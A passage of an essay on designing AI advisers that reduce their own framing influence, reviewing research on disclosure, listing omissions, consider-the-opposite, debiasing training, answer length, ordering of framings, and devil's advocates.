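In the lottery experiments, 84% of people followed bad advice when the adviser made the disclosure, compared with 52% when a third party made it. The share also fell from 88% to 50% when people could change their minds after the adviser had left. But with no disclosure at all, 52% followed the advice. These figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a third-party disclosure avoids the backfire without doing much to protect people. Third-party disclosures also have to reach people. In one study that Sah cites, only 8% of participants managed to find their own doctor on a public website that lists payments from industry.

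Loewenstein and colleagues explain that a second opinion also helped, but only when people saw the biased and unbiased advice at the same time, each was labelled correctly, and the biased advice was clearly biased.

Other experiments found that disclosure made advice less biased when advisers had a reputation to protect or when listeners could punish them. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure could also reduce bias where people expect advisers to put clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these experiments made deliberate lying unrealistically obvious. Some advisers knew the range containing the true answer and recommended a number outside it, whereas a doctor with ties to a drug company may sincerely believe that the company's drug is best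 and recommend it without lying. This objection applies strongly to AI advisers, whose slant usually comes from training and not from a decision to deceive.

### What carries over to AI

The social pressure probably carries over least to chatbots. A chatbot loses no bonus when a user ignores it, and the user can decide alone. The weaker pressure might help explain why the warning about ChatGPT's political bias reduced ChatGPT's influence, since the warning came from the researchers rather than from ChatGPT. The tendency to discount advice too little seems more likely to carry over, because it depends on how people use numbers and arguments rather than on who supplies them. The expertise effect might also carry over, if a chatbot that admits it learned mostly from surgeons sounds like an authority on surgery.

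It is less clear whether disclosure would make an AI's advice more biased. A model may have no guilt for disclosure to relieve, but it has learned from people who do, so it might act as they would. Its developer might also work less hard to remove a slant after adding a disclaimer. Developers can test whether disclosure changes the model's advice by comparing its answers to the same questions with and without an instruction to disclose.

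Unlike a broker who knows about a commission, an AI adviser may also be unable to report its own slant, because it may have no information about what its training favoured. It would be safer for the developer to publish a measured result, such as "In tests, people who used this adviser chose surgery 12 points more often than people who had no advice."

### Naming what is missing

The most specific disclosure lists the considerations that the advice left out. The fault-tree results give some reason to expect this to work. People who saw the starting, ignition and mischief branches attributed 39% of the failures to those three combined, whereas people who didn't see them attributed only 14% to everything unlisted.

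Asking people about the missing side may also help. In another experiment, Brenner and colleagues asked half of a group of 149 students whether they expected the missing side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than those they had read. With the question, the difference in predictions between people who had read opposite sides fell from 7.1 votes to 2.7. Students who answered it rated the missing side as only slightly weaker on average, so they seem not to have been thinking about that side until asked. The experiment used only two cases, and the question may simply have pushed predictions towards the middle.

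For the waste site, an adviser could combine the two:

> This advice leaves out who buried the waste and what the clinics would cost to run. Do you expect these points to strengthen or weaken the case for sealing the site?

Research on AI errors also supports being specific. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which telling people where a system tends to fail helped them catch its mistakes on three kinds of task. But none of these experiments attached a list of omissions to a recommendation, so the evidence for such lists is still indirect.

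A sensible rule is to put anything that could reverse the recommendation in the advice itself, and to list whatever else the advice leaves out. If the adviser knows that people were injured at the last rally, the mayor needs to hear about the injuries, not just that the advice leaves them out.

Summaries need particular care because they have to omit most of the original. Suppose a drug lowered blood pressure for six months in a trial of 40 patients under 60. If a model shortens this to "the drug lowers blood pressure", it drops the duration, the size of the trial and the patients' age, so an 80-year-old reader can't tell that the trial included no one their age. Someone can check for such omissions by listing the essential points of the original before seeing the summary, then counting how many are missing. Asking the same model what it left out is a weaker check because it may omit the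 same points again.

### Who writes the list?

An adviser that lists what its advice leaves out still chooses what to list. It could mention the clinics' running costs, which make its recommendation look better, but not what a government owes its present citizens. The official might then think the list is complete. A second list of what the first one left out would have the same problem.

How an adviser divides a list also matters. *Fault trees*, the original 1978 paper, reports that splitting one branch into two made that cause seem more important. Even a complete list can mislead. Ordinary people who saw the full tree blamed the battery for 26% of failures, while mechanics blamed it for 41%. People who saw only the battery, fuel and engine branches said 43%, closer to the mechanics' figure. Naming every branch may have led people to spread the blame too evenly.

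A partial remedy is to settle on a checklist before anyone knows what the advice will be. Medicine already has such a checklist for patient decision aids, which are leaflets or tools that set out a patient's options. The criteria in the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) include stating the decision, listing the options and describing the good and bad features of each. A Cochrane review of randomised trials found that decision aids improve patients' knowledge. The review compared whole aids with other kinds of care, so it can't show how much of the benefit comes from having a checklist.

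Better knowledge does not always change what people choose. Caton and colleagues describe a trial with 470 kidney patients in which a decision aid called iChoose Kidney improved knowledge of the risk of death more than standard education did, but did not significantly affect which treatment patients preferred. In a small pilot of another tool, doctors described the best, worst and most likely outcome of each option, and their patients became less likely to start dialysis. Neither result shows which patients made better choices.

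An AI adviser could use a fixed checklist for each common type of question. For medical treatment, the checklist might cover the alternatives (including doing nothing), the benefits and harms of each and when they occur, whether the choice is reversible, and how good the evidence is. People who favour different options should help write it. The adviser would have to answer every item or mark it "not assessed", so users could see what was left out and the adviser couldn't choose which gaps to admit.

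Visible gaps can mislead too. Brenner and colleagues cite research suggesting that people treat a missing feature as if it were below average, so a new treatment with several unanswered items may look worse than it is. The adviser should say why an item is blank, because the patient should respond differently to "nobody has studied this yet" than to "I did not look this up."

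## Correcting frames for people or training people to correct them

A checklist makes the adviser report gaps in its advice, but users could also look for them. A patient told only the survival rate can work out the death rate, and an official who hears the case for sealing the waste site can ask what would make sealing it a mistake. Leaving this work to users gives the adviser less control over what they consider, but they may not bother or may not know enough to do it well.

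### Considering the opposite

The simplest way to get people to look for the other side is to ask them for reasons their own judgement might be wrong. Psychologists call this consider-the-opposite. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested it in two experiments, one on how people weigh new evidence about a social issue and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, it reduced bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

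Roberto (2017) describes an experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty judged research about it. People told to be fair still thought the evidence favoured their own side. Others had to imagine that a study's results had pointed the opposite way, and they stopped rating the studies they agreed with as better. The instruction to be fair probably failed because people already thought they were being fair.

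Lord and colleagues also gave people materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious, and this too worked better than telling them to be fair. So the method doesn't depend on people thinking of the opposite possibility entirely on their own.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested the consider-the-opposite strategy against anchoring, in which people's estimates drift towards a number they have just considered. An experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel to 60 German mechanics and car dealers and asked what it was worth. Before they answered, he mentioned his own guess, either 2,800 or 5,000 marks, and asked half of them for arguments against that price. The last two rows below are calculated from the published averages.

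| Experimenter's guess | Estimate without reasons | Estimate after reasons against the guess |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Gap | 1,043 | 347 |
| Average | 3,042 | 2,957 |

The question cut the gap by two-thirds and hardly moved the average. The party labels in Druckman's disease problem also cut the frame gap, but they moved the average a long way. However, each group had only 15 experts. The experimenter also introduced the question by saying that a friend thought the price was too high (or too low). The other experts weren't told this, so some of the improvement may have come from the friend's opinion and not from the reasons the experts thought of.

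### Why a question can work when a warning fails

Mussweiler and colleagues explain anchoring as a problem of what comes to mind:

1. A mechanic considers whether the car could be worth 5,000 marks.
2. He tests the idea by looking for facts that fit it, such as tidy bodywork.
3. Those facts then come to mind more easily than facts that suggest a lower price.
4. He bases his estimate on whatever comes to mind easily, so it ends up too high.

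Asking the mechanic what argues against the price brings the missing facts to mind before the final estimate. A warning supplies no facts, so the mechanic has to guess how far to adjust. Mussweiler and colleagues cite earlier work in which warning people about anchoring, and even telling them its direction, did not reduce it. Röseler (2024) reports three replications with 657 people, which found robust anchoring and, again, no evidence that a warning changed it. The replications did not test consider-the-opposite.

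A second experiment by Mussweiler and colleagues suggests that listing reasons shifts people's estimates in the direction those reasons support. They asked 31 students to estimate the chances of two political events, such as Chancellor Kohl winning the next German election, after considering a supposedly random figure of 20% or 80%. Some students first listed three reasons why the event would happen, and others listed three reasons why it wouldn't. Listing reasons for the event raised estimates by about half a standard deviation, whichever figure the students had seen.

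Students who gave no reasons made estimates 0.76 standard deviations higher after seeing 80% than after seeing 20%. Among students who argued against the figure they saw, estimates were 0.38 standard deviations lower after 80% than after 20%. The groups had only about ten students each, so the size of this reversal is very uncertain, but it suggests that people can overcorrect. Mussweiler and colleagues warn that considering the opposite can distort a judgement that was accurate to begin with. An adviser that asks every patient why surgery might be wrong may turn some against surgery even though its wording had not influenced them.

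The method also depends on what the person knows. Even the car experts thought of an average of only 1.33 reasons why 2,800 marks was too low, compared with 2.67 why 5,000 was too high. An official who doesn't know geology won't think of the clay under the waste site, and demanding a longer list of reasons can backfire.

### What one training session can do

If the adviser asks the question every time, people still rely on the adviser to ask it. Training is meant to give them the habit of questioning advice without a prompt.

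*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested training people to reduce their biases with a 30-minute video and a computer game that took about an hour. In the first game, players searched for a missing neighbour and made judgements that invite bias. After each level they got feedback on how biased they had been, practice, and advice such as considering alternative explanations. The first experiment covered confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already thinks), explaining people's behaviour by their character instead of their situation, and thinking oneself less biased than others. The second covered anchoring, judging probability by resemblance, and assuming others think as one does.

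The table shows how far bias fell from its level before training. By convention, an effect size of 0.8 counts as large.

| Training | Reduction at once | Reduction later | Effect size at once | Effect size later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% after 8 weeks | 1.68 | 1.11 |
| First video | 19% | 20% after 8 weeks | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Second game | 32% | 24% after 12 weeks | 1.74 | 1.16 |
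| Second video | 26% | 19% after 12 weeks | 1.75 | 1.07 |

These results are impressive for a single session. In the first experiment, the game even reduced forms of confirmation bias it hadn't covered. But neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test again. Recognising a bias was also different from resisting it. Straight after training, people who had watched a video were better at identifying biases than people who had played a game, but the games reduced overall bias more.

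Framing wasn't among the six biases, and Morewedge and colleagues list it as a tool for steering people towards better decisions. We therefore can't assume that someone who has played these games will notice when an adviser mentions only the survivors.

The usual objection to such training is that people don't use it outside the test. Weather forecasters, for example, judge the chance of rain well but are overconfident about general knowledge. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) reports a test for such transfer among 290 graduate business students in Paris. The students played the first game either before or after a class exercise that nobody had linked to it. In the exercise, based on the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, they ran a racing team and had to decide whether to race in cold weather. Two graphs, read together,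 showed that the engine would almost certainly fail.

Of the untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the trained ones, a reduction of 13 points, or about 19% of the untrained rate. (One version of the paper gives the reduction as 29%, which doesn't match its own figures.) Students who had trained 11 days earlier did not differ significantly from those who had trained more than six weeks earlier.

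The comparison wasn't randomised, because students chose their own training dates, and the trained group also scored higher on a test of careful thinking. Sellier and colleagues still found the effect after adjusting for the difference in scores, and also when they compared only students who had played within a few days of the exercise. The training probably did help, though most of the trained students still made the wrong choice.

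The students' written explanations suggest how the training helped. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (an average of 1.45, compared with 2.07 for untrained students) but not significantly more against it (1.23, compared with 1.08). They seem to have become less eager to support the tempting option, but not much better at finding objections to it. If so, training may make people more cautious about an adviser's arguments, but someone else will still have to supply the counterarguments. However, students may have written these explanations to justify decisions they had already made.

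### Statistics courses and framing

*Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students* (Borracci, Arribalzaga and Thierer, 2020) tested whether a statistics course makes people less susceptible to framing. In Argentina, 79 medical students and 93 medical residents answered a questionnaire before and after the course, which lasted a semester for students and two months for residents. The table gives the effect sizes for the four types of framing that had the clearest effects before the course.

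| Type of framing | Students before | Students after | Residents before | Residents after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute: chance of a drug working or not working | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 1.03 |
| Number size: 1 to 2 feels larger than 101 to 102 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Pseudo-certainty: removing one risk beats an equal cut in overall risk | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Goal: benefits of acting or costs of not acting | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.35 |

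The effect of goal framing fell among both students and residents. The effect of attribute framing, the type closest to the contrast between "90% survive" and "10% die", barely changed among students and grew among residents.

The questionnaire also included a version of the disease problem. The students' frame gap was 12 points before the course and 4 points in the opposite direction after it, while the residents' gap fell from 17 points to 11. Respondents could also answer that the two programmes were equivalent, since both save 200 people on average. The number of such answers fell from 30 to 19 out of 344, though it should have risen if the course had taught people to recognise equivalent options despite the wording.

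Even the improvements are hard to attribute to the courses. There was no untrained group, and everyone answered the same questions twice, so they may have remembered the questions or become more consistent with practice. The answers were also anonymous, so Borracci and colleagues couldn't match each person's first answers with their second.

It is surprising that attribute framing survived, because skill with numbers seems to protect people from it. *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect* (Peters and Levin, 2008) describes an experiment in which people rated a student who got either 74% of an exam right or 26% wrong. The wording had less effect on people who were good with numbers, presumably because they worked out the other figure themselves.

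In Peters and Levin's experiment, 108 students considered choices modelled on the disease problem. When they rated the certain option alone, framing moved the less numerate students by 1.27 points on a seven-point scale and the more numerate by 0.40. When they chose between the certain option and the gamble, framing moved the two groups by 1.29 and 1.00 points, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. A numerate person can easily convert a percentage but must still decide how much risk to accept. A short course may also reduce framing effects less than years of being comfortable with numbers.

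### When the AI is the teacher

An AI adviser could train people while it advises them. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a 2024 experiment in which 628 people chose the best exercise for fictional characters. Some got an ordinary explanation of the AI's recommendation. Others got a contrastive explanation, which compared the recommendation with the choice a typical person would make. It might explain why running is better than Pilates for someone who wants to lose weight.

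Everyone then made five choices without help. After adjustment for earlier scores, people who had seen the contrastive explanations got 47% right, compared with 39% for those who had seen ordinary explanations and 32% for those who never had AI help. The contrast seems to have helped by addressing a mistake the person was likely to make. People's sense of competence didn't reflect how much they had learned, so a developer can't measure learning by asking people how competent they feel.

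The explanations did not make people better at catching the AI's errors. When its recommendation was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. In those cases the alternative it mentioned was also wrong, so the comparison couldn't lead them to the right answer. The experiment also measured learning only immediately afterwards.

Training people could also undermine the goal of reducing the adviser's influence. Participants learned to choose as the researchers' fitness expert would, which is fine for exercise. But an adviser that kept explaining why sealing the waste site is better than building clinics could teach the official to count lives and forget duties to present citizens. The official would then apply the adviser's slant even when deciding alone.

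*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) compared giving people counterarguments on political questions with making them produce their own. Most of the experiment's 527 American participants talked to a chatbot. Some defended their own view while the chatbot argued against it, and others had to argue against their own view while the chatbot defended it.

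At first, supplied counterarguments moved people's positions 0.20 standard deviations further towards the other side than having people argue against themselves did. People who argued against themselves moved no further than those who wrote an essay against their own view without the chatbot, and they reported understanding the other side less well.

Two weeks later, the people who had argued against themselves had become slightly more inclined in general to take other people's perspectives. This fits the older idea that arguments have longer-lasting effects when people produce them themselves. But Zhu and colleagues found this increase in an exploratory analysis, about a third of participants had dropped out by then, and the comparison group had only ten people.

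The experiment was also a hard test for self-generated arguments, because a fluent chatbot was defending the view people were trying to question. About 17% of those who had to argue against their own view never did so. A friendlier chatbot that looked for common ground did better than one that tried to win. An adviser that asks a user for an objection should therefore help the user improve it rather than start by rebutting it.

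### Nudges and boosts

The choice between correcting frames and training people to correct them resembles a public policy debate about nudges. A nudge steers people toward a choice by presenting the options differently, without removing any of them. For example, Morewedge and colleagues cite a study in which university staff were 36% more likely to get a flu jab when they were given an appointment they could cancel than when they were sent a link to book one.

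The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff contrast nudges with boosts, which build people's ability to decide. One of their tests is whether the effect lasts after the intervention stops. People tend to return to their old behaviour after a nudge, but a boost leaves them with a skill they can keep using. By this test, a counterframe is closer to a nudge, since a patient who has read both figures may not think of the missing figure when later shown only one. Unlike a default appointment, though, a counterframe works by giving people more to think about.

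The best argument for nudging is that an adviser has to frame the choice somehow, so it might as well pick the framing that misleads least. Nudges also reach people who are too tired, ill or busy to learn. Critics reply that a nudge usually helps with one decision and leaves the person no better prepared for the next.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff argue for boosts on the grounds of autonomy. A boost works only if people cooperate with it, and they can use the skill for their own goals. This matters most when the designer doesn't know what people want or may not act in their interests. Both can be true of an AI adviser's developer, who can't know how each user weighs survival against quality of life and may profit from some of the answers.

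But boosts can shift the blame to users. A developer could release a slanted adviser, add a short course on framing, and hold users responsible for whatever they failed to notice. The benefits may also go mainly to people who need them least. In Buçinca's experiment, people who were already inclined to consider other views scored 52% after contrastive explanations, compared with 42% for the rest.

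### Dividing the work

For wording, it is better for the adviser to correct the frame than to train people to do it. In DeKay's replication, completing the descriptions took only a few extra words and more than halved the frame gap, while months of studying statistics left attribute framing largely intact. These were different tests on different people, but completing the descriptions took far less effort. The correction is also easy to check, because the survivors and the deaths must add up to the total. The adviser should supply missing facts too, since users can't think of facts they have never heard of.

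Users are better able than an adviser to identify considerations that depend on their own lives. Before a patient decides on surgery, an adviser could ask, "What might make you regret this choice?" She might answer that her daughter is getting married in six weeks, which a list of standard objections would not include. The adviser can then explain how long recovery takes and raise any serious objection she has missed.

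This division works only if the developer wants to correct the adviser's influence. A patient whose adviser offers no second framing has to ask for one. It may be most useful to teach her the narrow habit of working out what happens to the rest of the patients whenever she hears a percentage.

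## How many framings and arguments to show, and in what order

An adviser that used every remedy would write a very long answer, and the official deciding about the waste site might read only the first paragraph. The adviser therefore has to decide how much to show and what to show first.

### Reading time and working memory

Adults typically read about 240 words a minute, so a 300-word answer takes 75 seconds to read and a 1,500-word answer takes more than six minutes. Working memory is a tighter limit than reading time, because most people can hold only about four separate items in mind at once. An official who compares two projects on six considerations has twelve judgements to track, and will probably rely on the few that stand out.

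AI advisers tend to write too much. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) attributes this to models learning in training that people see longer and broader answers as more helpful. Readers then have to use working memory to filter out what they don't need.

Each added framing or argument lengthens a reply, and students' conversations with an AI tutor offer some evidence that longer replies are harder to understand. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) reports that each extra 100 words in a reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student then showed understanding. If that rate held, 300 extra words would roughly halve the odds (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). But the researchers didn't set the length of the replies, and the tutor may have given longer ones to badly confused students. Concrete explanations were associated with better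 understanding even after allowing for length, so an adviser that needs to save space shouldn't start by cutting concrete detail.

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) suggests that medium-length answers help people spot an AI's errors better than very short or long ones, although its experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of extra reading time.

### When a long list of objections backfires

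*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) is the best-known warning against too many counterarguments. It studied hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once we know how it turned out. Students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some read that the British had won, some read that the Gurkhas had won, and a control group did not learn the outcome. Students who knew the outcome then listed either two or ten ways the war could have gone differently, and estimated how likely each side had been to win.

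The table shows the average probability given to the outcome that students had read about. (In the first experiment they rated the opposite outcome, so the figures are 100% minus their answers.)

| Experiment | No outcome given | Outcome, no list | Outcome, 2 thoughts | Outcome, 10 thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 56 students | 44.8% | – | 55.3% | 75.9% |
| Second, 79 students | 48.3% | 58.2% | 54.3% | 68.0% |

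In the second experiment, students who tried to list ten alternatives were more convinced that the real outcome had been likely than students who listed none. Listing two alternatives didn't increase the bias or significantly reduce it.

Sanna and colleagues attribute this to how hard the task felt. Students asked for ten alternatives struggled, averaging fewer than seven in the first experiment. They seem to have concluded from the difficulty that there weren't many alternatives. Psychologists call this the ease-of-retrieval effect. In the original 1991 demonstration, people who had to recall twelve examples of their own assertiveness rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to recall six.

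There are good reasons to doubt the effect. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 263 studies and found a medium-sized effect, which they thought publication bias might have inflated. Feelings of ease explained only a third to a half of it. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) reanalysed their data and found that seven results, each from fewer than ten people, strongly influenced the estimate. After a correction for publication bias that gave larger studies more weight, the average effect was practically zero.

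Large replications have failed too. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer repeated the assertiveness experiment with 661 people and found no evidence of an effect. In three of their four studies, people did find the harder task more difficult, but their judgements didn't change accordingly. An earlier replication with more than 1,300 people also failed.

The two hindsight experiments are also a weak basis for any rule about advice because they are small and a journal has withdrawn a different paper by Sanna. Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* (2013) reports that the withdrawn paper, also about subjective ease, had invalid data. The retraction notice doesn't cover the 2002 paper, and it clears Sanna's co-authors of responsibility.

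The effect may also depend on the person. In *When less is more and more is less* (2019), people read a testimonial in favour of physician-assisted suicide and produced either two or seven counterarguments. Those who produced seven were less favourable to the practice than those who produced two if they were low in need for cognition, meaning that they don't much enjoy effortful thinking, but more favourable if they were high in it. An adviser that doesn't know a user's need for cognition can't use this result to choose the better number.

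An adviser that wants users to consider the opposite can avoid the dispute by asking for one or two reasons. This is quicker, and even if the backfire is real, it shouldn't occur when the task is easy.

### Reading objections is different from producing them

Someone who reads ten objections hasn't had to think of them, so they can't misinterpret the difficulty of doing so. A dense text might still feel hard to read, but Weingarten and Hutchinson treat that as a separate experience from the difficulty of bringing ideas to mind.

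Advice on correcting myths has not always distinguished reading counterarguments from producing them. Cook and Lewandowsky, in *The Debunking Handbook Part 3*, warned of an "overkill backfire effect" from using too many counterarguments. Ecker and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Refutations of Equivocal Claims*, where people read the counterarguments. In three experiments, four to six counterarguments reduced belief in a claim at least as much as two did. Irrelevant counterarguments did not reduce belief, even though people rated them as moderately persuasive. The 2020 edition of the handbook calls backfire effects "elusive".

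An adviser therefore doesn't need to leave out a fourth good objection for fear of strengthening the user's original view, though it can leave out a weak one that would waste the user's time. Ecker's experiments don't show what happens with twenty objections, or when an adviser surrounds objections with several pages of other text.

*Agentic Path Maps* (2026) tested the number of alternatives more directly. People reviewed results from an AI agent that had analysed some data. Analysts can reasonably make different choices with the same data and reach different answers, so some people saw a single extreme result, while others saw three or nine analyses. One of the measures was the weight of advice:

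$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

People who saw several analyses gave the extreme result less weight, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely), and ended up closer to the median of all the analyses. Showing nine analyses worked better than showing three, but the extra benefit was smaller than that of moving beyond a single result, and nine took more mental effort. Three seems a reasonable default for ordinary questions, with more for serious ones. This may not apply to moral framings, because they have no median to show which of them is extreme.

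Alternatives can also frustrate people if the adviser doesn't help them choose. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an AI showed some physicians several divergent treatments, and some of them complained that it gave opposing recommendations with similar confidence. It showed others only treatments to avoid, and many of them said they would rather know what to do. An adviser could prevent some of these complaints by saying which considerations would favour each option, though the complaints don't show that the physicians made worse decisions.

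### The first framing has an advantage

If an adviser shows a free-speech framing today and a public-safety framing next week, the order may determine which one has more influence. Chong and Druckman (2010), in *Dynamic Public Opinion*, found that competing political messages cancelled out when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one (a recency effect), but people who processed the messages more deliberately gave more weight to the earlier ones (a primacy effect).

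*Bias in Political Communication Experiments* (Druckman and Leeper, 2010) attributes the difference to what people store in memory. Some people update an opinion as they read and may forget the reasons behind it. A later framing then has to overcome that opinion. Others store separate points and form an opinion only when asked for one, by which time they may have forgotten the earlier message. Someone reading advice to make a decision is probably more like the first group, which is a reason to choose the opening framing carefully.

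The advantage of the first framing grows when people choose what to read next. *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability* (Druckman, Fein and Leeper, 2012) studied opinions about health care policy over time and let some participants select their own information. Those participants kept the opinion they had formed from the first framing and rejected later framings, much as if the first had been repeated several times.

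An adviser that puts its counterarguments behind a "see the other side" button may reach few users with them. By the time users see the button, they have read the advice and may have made up their minds. In Taber and Lodge's experiments, the students who knew most about politics mainly chose arguments from their own side, and they would probably ignore such a button too. Even a counterargument that moves its readers by 20 points has an average effect of only 2 points across all users if 10% of them open it.

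A serious objection belongs in the answer itself, close to the recommendation, unless most users turn out to press the button to see it. They might, since pressing one button takes less effort than choosing among political articles, and someone who wants good advice may be more curious than someone reading about politics. A developer can easily check by counting the clicks.

### Asking for the person's view before giving advice

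An adviser can also let the user answer first. The official might say which project seems better, and why, before seeing any recommendation. This is a kind of cognitive forcing, a system design that makes people think before they can accept the system's answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs in *To Trust or to Think*, in which people had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations alone did. But people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, as Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*.

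Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of psychiatric patients becoming violent. They failed particularly among people low in need for cognition. *Graphionale* (2026) found that, on verbal reasoning tasks, diagrams of the argument behind an AI's answer reduced misplaced trust only among people high in need for cognition. A developer who tests such features mainly on colleagues who enjoy effortful thinking may overestimate how well they work.

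People who commit to a view first still move towards the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own assessment before seeing the AI's, then moved about halfway towards it on average (a weight of advice of 0.51). They relied on the AI more under time pressure. Moving halfway is sensible if the AI is about as accurate as the pathologist and makes different errors, but it means a slanted adviser still has plenty of influence when people give their own view first.

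Adding more questions doesn't seem to help. Ghosh and colleagues asked 214 people to review AI-written plans and drafts, some with deliberate errors. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another about what would happen if a step changed, a third answered both kinds, and a fourth got no questions. In the raw results, the assumptions group overlooked the fewest errors, significantly fewer than the what-if group, and answering both kinds was no better than answering the assumptions questions alone. But no group differed significantly from the one without questions, and after adjustment for individual differences the assumptions group was less accurate than that group. The experiment therefore gives little support for asking either question. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, although the people who answered it overlooked errors most often.

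Asking about the user's needs can have an unexpected downside. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who answered an AI's clarifying questions then spent less time reviewing its response, whether or not it contained an error. Perhaps they assumed that an answer based on their own information would suit them. Asking "Which way are you leaning, and why?" could have the same effect, and could also make people hold on to an early view that came from a slanted source. One such question still seems worth the risk for a decision about surgery or a waste site, but would mostly be annoying for a phone contract.

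### A 300-word budget

Suppose the official has said which project looks better, and the adviser now has room for about 300 words. The adviser recommends sealing the waste site. The table lists the parts in the order the official would read them.

| What to show | Words | What the choice rests on |
|---|---|---|
| How many people live and die under each project | 60 | Evidence that complete descriptions reduce framing effects |
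| The recommendation, and equal worth as its main reason | 60 | Judgement: readers look for the recommendation early |
| Waiting: the clinics save more lives if the yearly chance of a clean-up is above 0.8% | 70 | Evidence against making it optional; judgement that it is the best factual objection |
| Duty: the clinics win if the official owes present citizens over 1.8 times as much | 60 | Evidence against making it optional; judgement that it is the best moral objection |
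| What is missing: who buried the waste, and the clinics' running costs | 50 | Indirect evidence that naming omissions helps |

Three of these parts also supply a framing, so the adviser doesn't need a separate paragraph for each one. The recommendation presents the choice as one about equal worth, and the two objections supply the framings about present claims and uncertain forecasts. The word counts are also a matter of judgement, since no experiment has compared ways of dividing up an answer like this.

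The adviser can put its reply to the waiting argument behind a link, along with the 200-year calculation and the earlier survey that suggested clay under the site, so the official can check them if they matter. The clay argument can stay there because newer surveys have made it very unlikely to change the decision, but it would have to move into the main answer if a later survey found clay.

The adviser should drop the story of the child who died far from a doctor, because the story shouldn't change the decision. The adviser can also drop any argument that repeats another, such as a separate paragraph on better technology when the argument for waiting already mentions it.

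With only 100 words, the adviser could shorten the first two parts, keep the objection that bears more on the reason the official gave, and name the other in one line. Cutting both objections to fit in a fuller defence of the recommendation would give the official less reason to question it.

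## Language models as devil's advocates when the answer can be checked

A second AI system can act as a devil's advocate, so the adviser doesn't have to write the objections to its own advice. The second system is instructed to argue against whatever the adviser or the group favours. If the question is factual, such as whether the waste site sits on clay, researchers can count how many people end up with the right answer.

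Counting right answers also separates over-reliance from under-reliance, which are easy to confuse. *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines over-reliance to include accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting the output when it is right. An objection that makes people distrust the adviser in general reduces over-reliance only by increasing under-reliance.

### Human devil's advocates

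Human devil's advocates do well in experiments that compare them with no disagreement. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that a related method, arguing for a complete rival plan, also improved on just taking an expert's advice.

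*Uncovering hidden profiles* describes an experiment in which team members each knew different facts and could identify the best option only by pooling them. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that discussed the problem freely, but they also had more personal friction, which could make a good decision harder to carry out. De Dreu and Weingart add that the benefits of disagreement disappear quickly as conflict intensifies.

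The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared devil's advocates with people who really disagreed. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018), an extract from Nemeth's book, describes one of the experiments. Participants considered how much compensation to award in a case and read arguments that seemed to come from other members of their group. Most of the group wanted a low award. In some versions, one member argued for a high award, and participants learned either that this member meant it or that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers had written all the arguments in advance, so they were identical in both cases.

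Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, found that people produced more and better solutions with a sincere dissenter than with a devil's advocate, whether the devil's advocate's real opinion was unknown, contradicted the assigned position or matched it. An earlier study found that a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for the view they already held. Nemeth explains in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

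Devil's advocates did worse even when people knew the advocates believed what they were arguing. Being assigned to object seems to weaken the effect. If so, a developer can't solve the problem by making an AI sound sincere, at least while users know that its job is to object. An assigned objection can still be better than none, as the more favourable studies found.

### Challenging the group or challenging the AI

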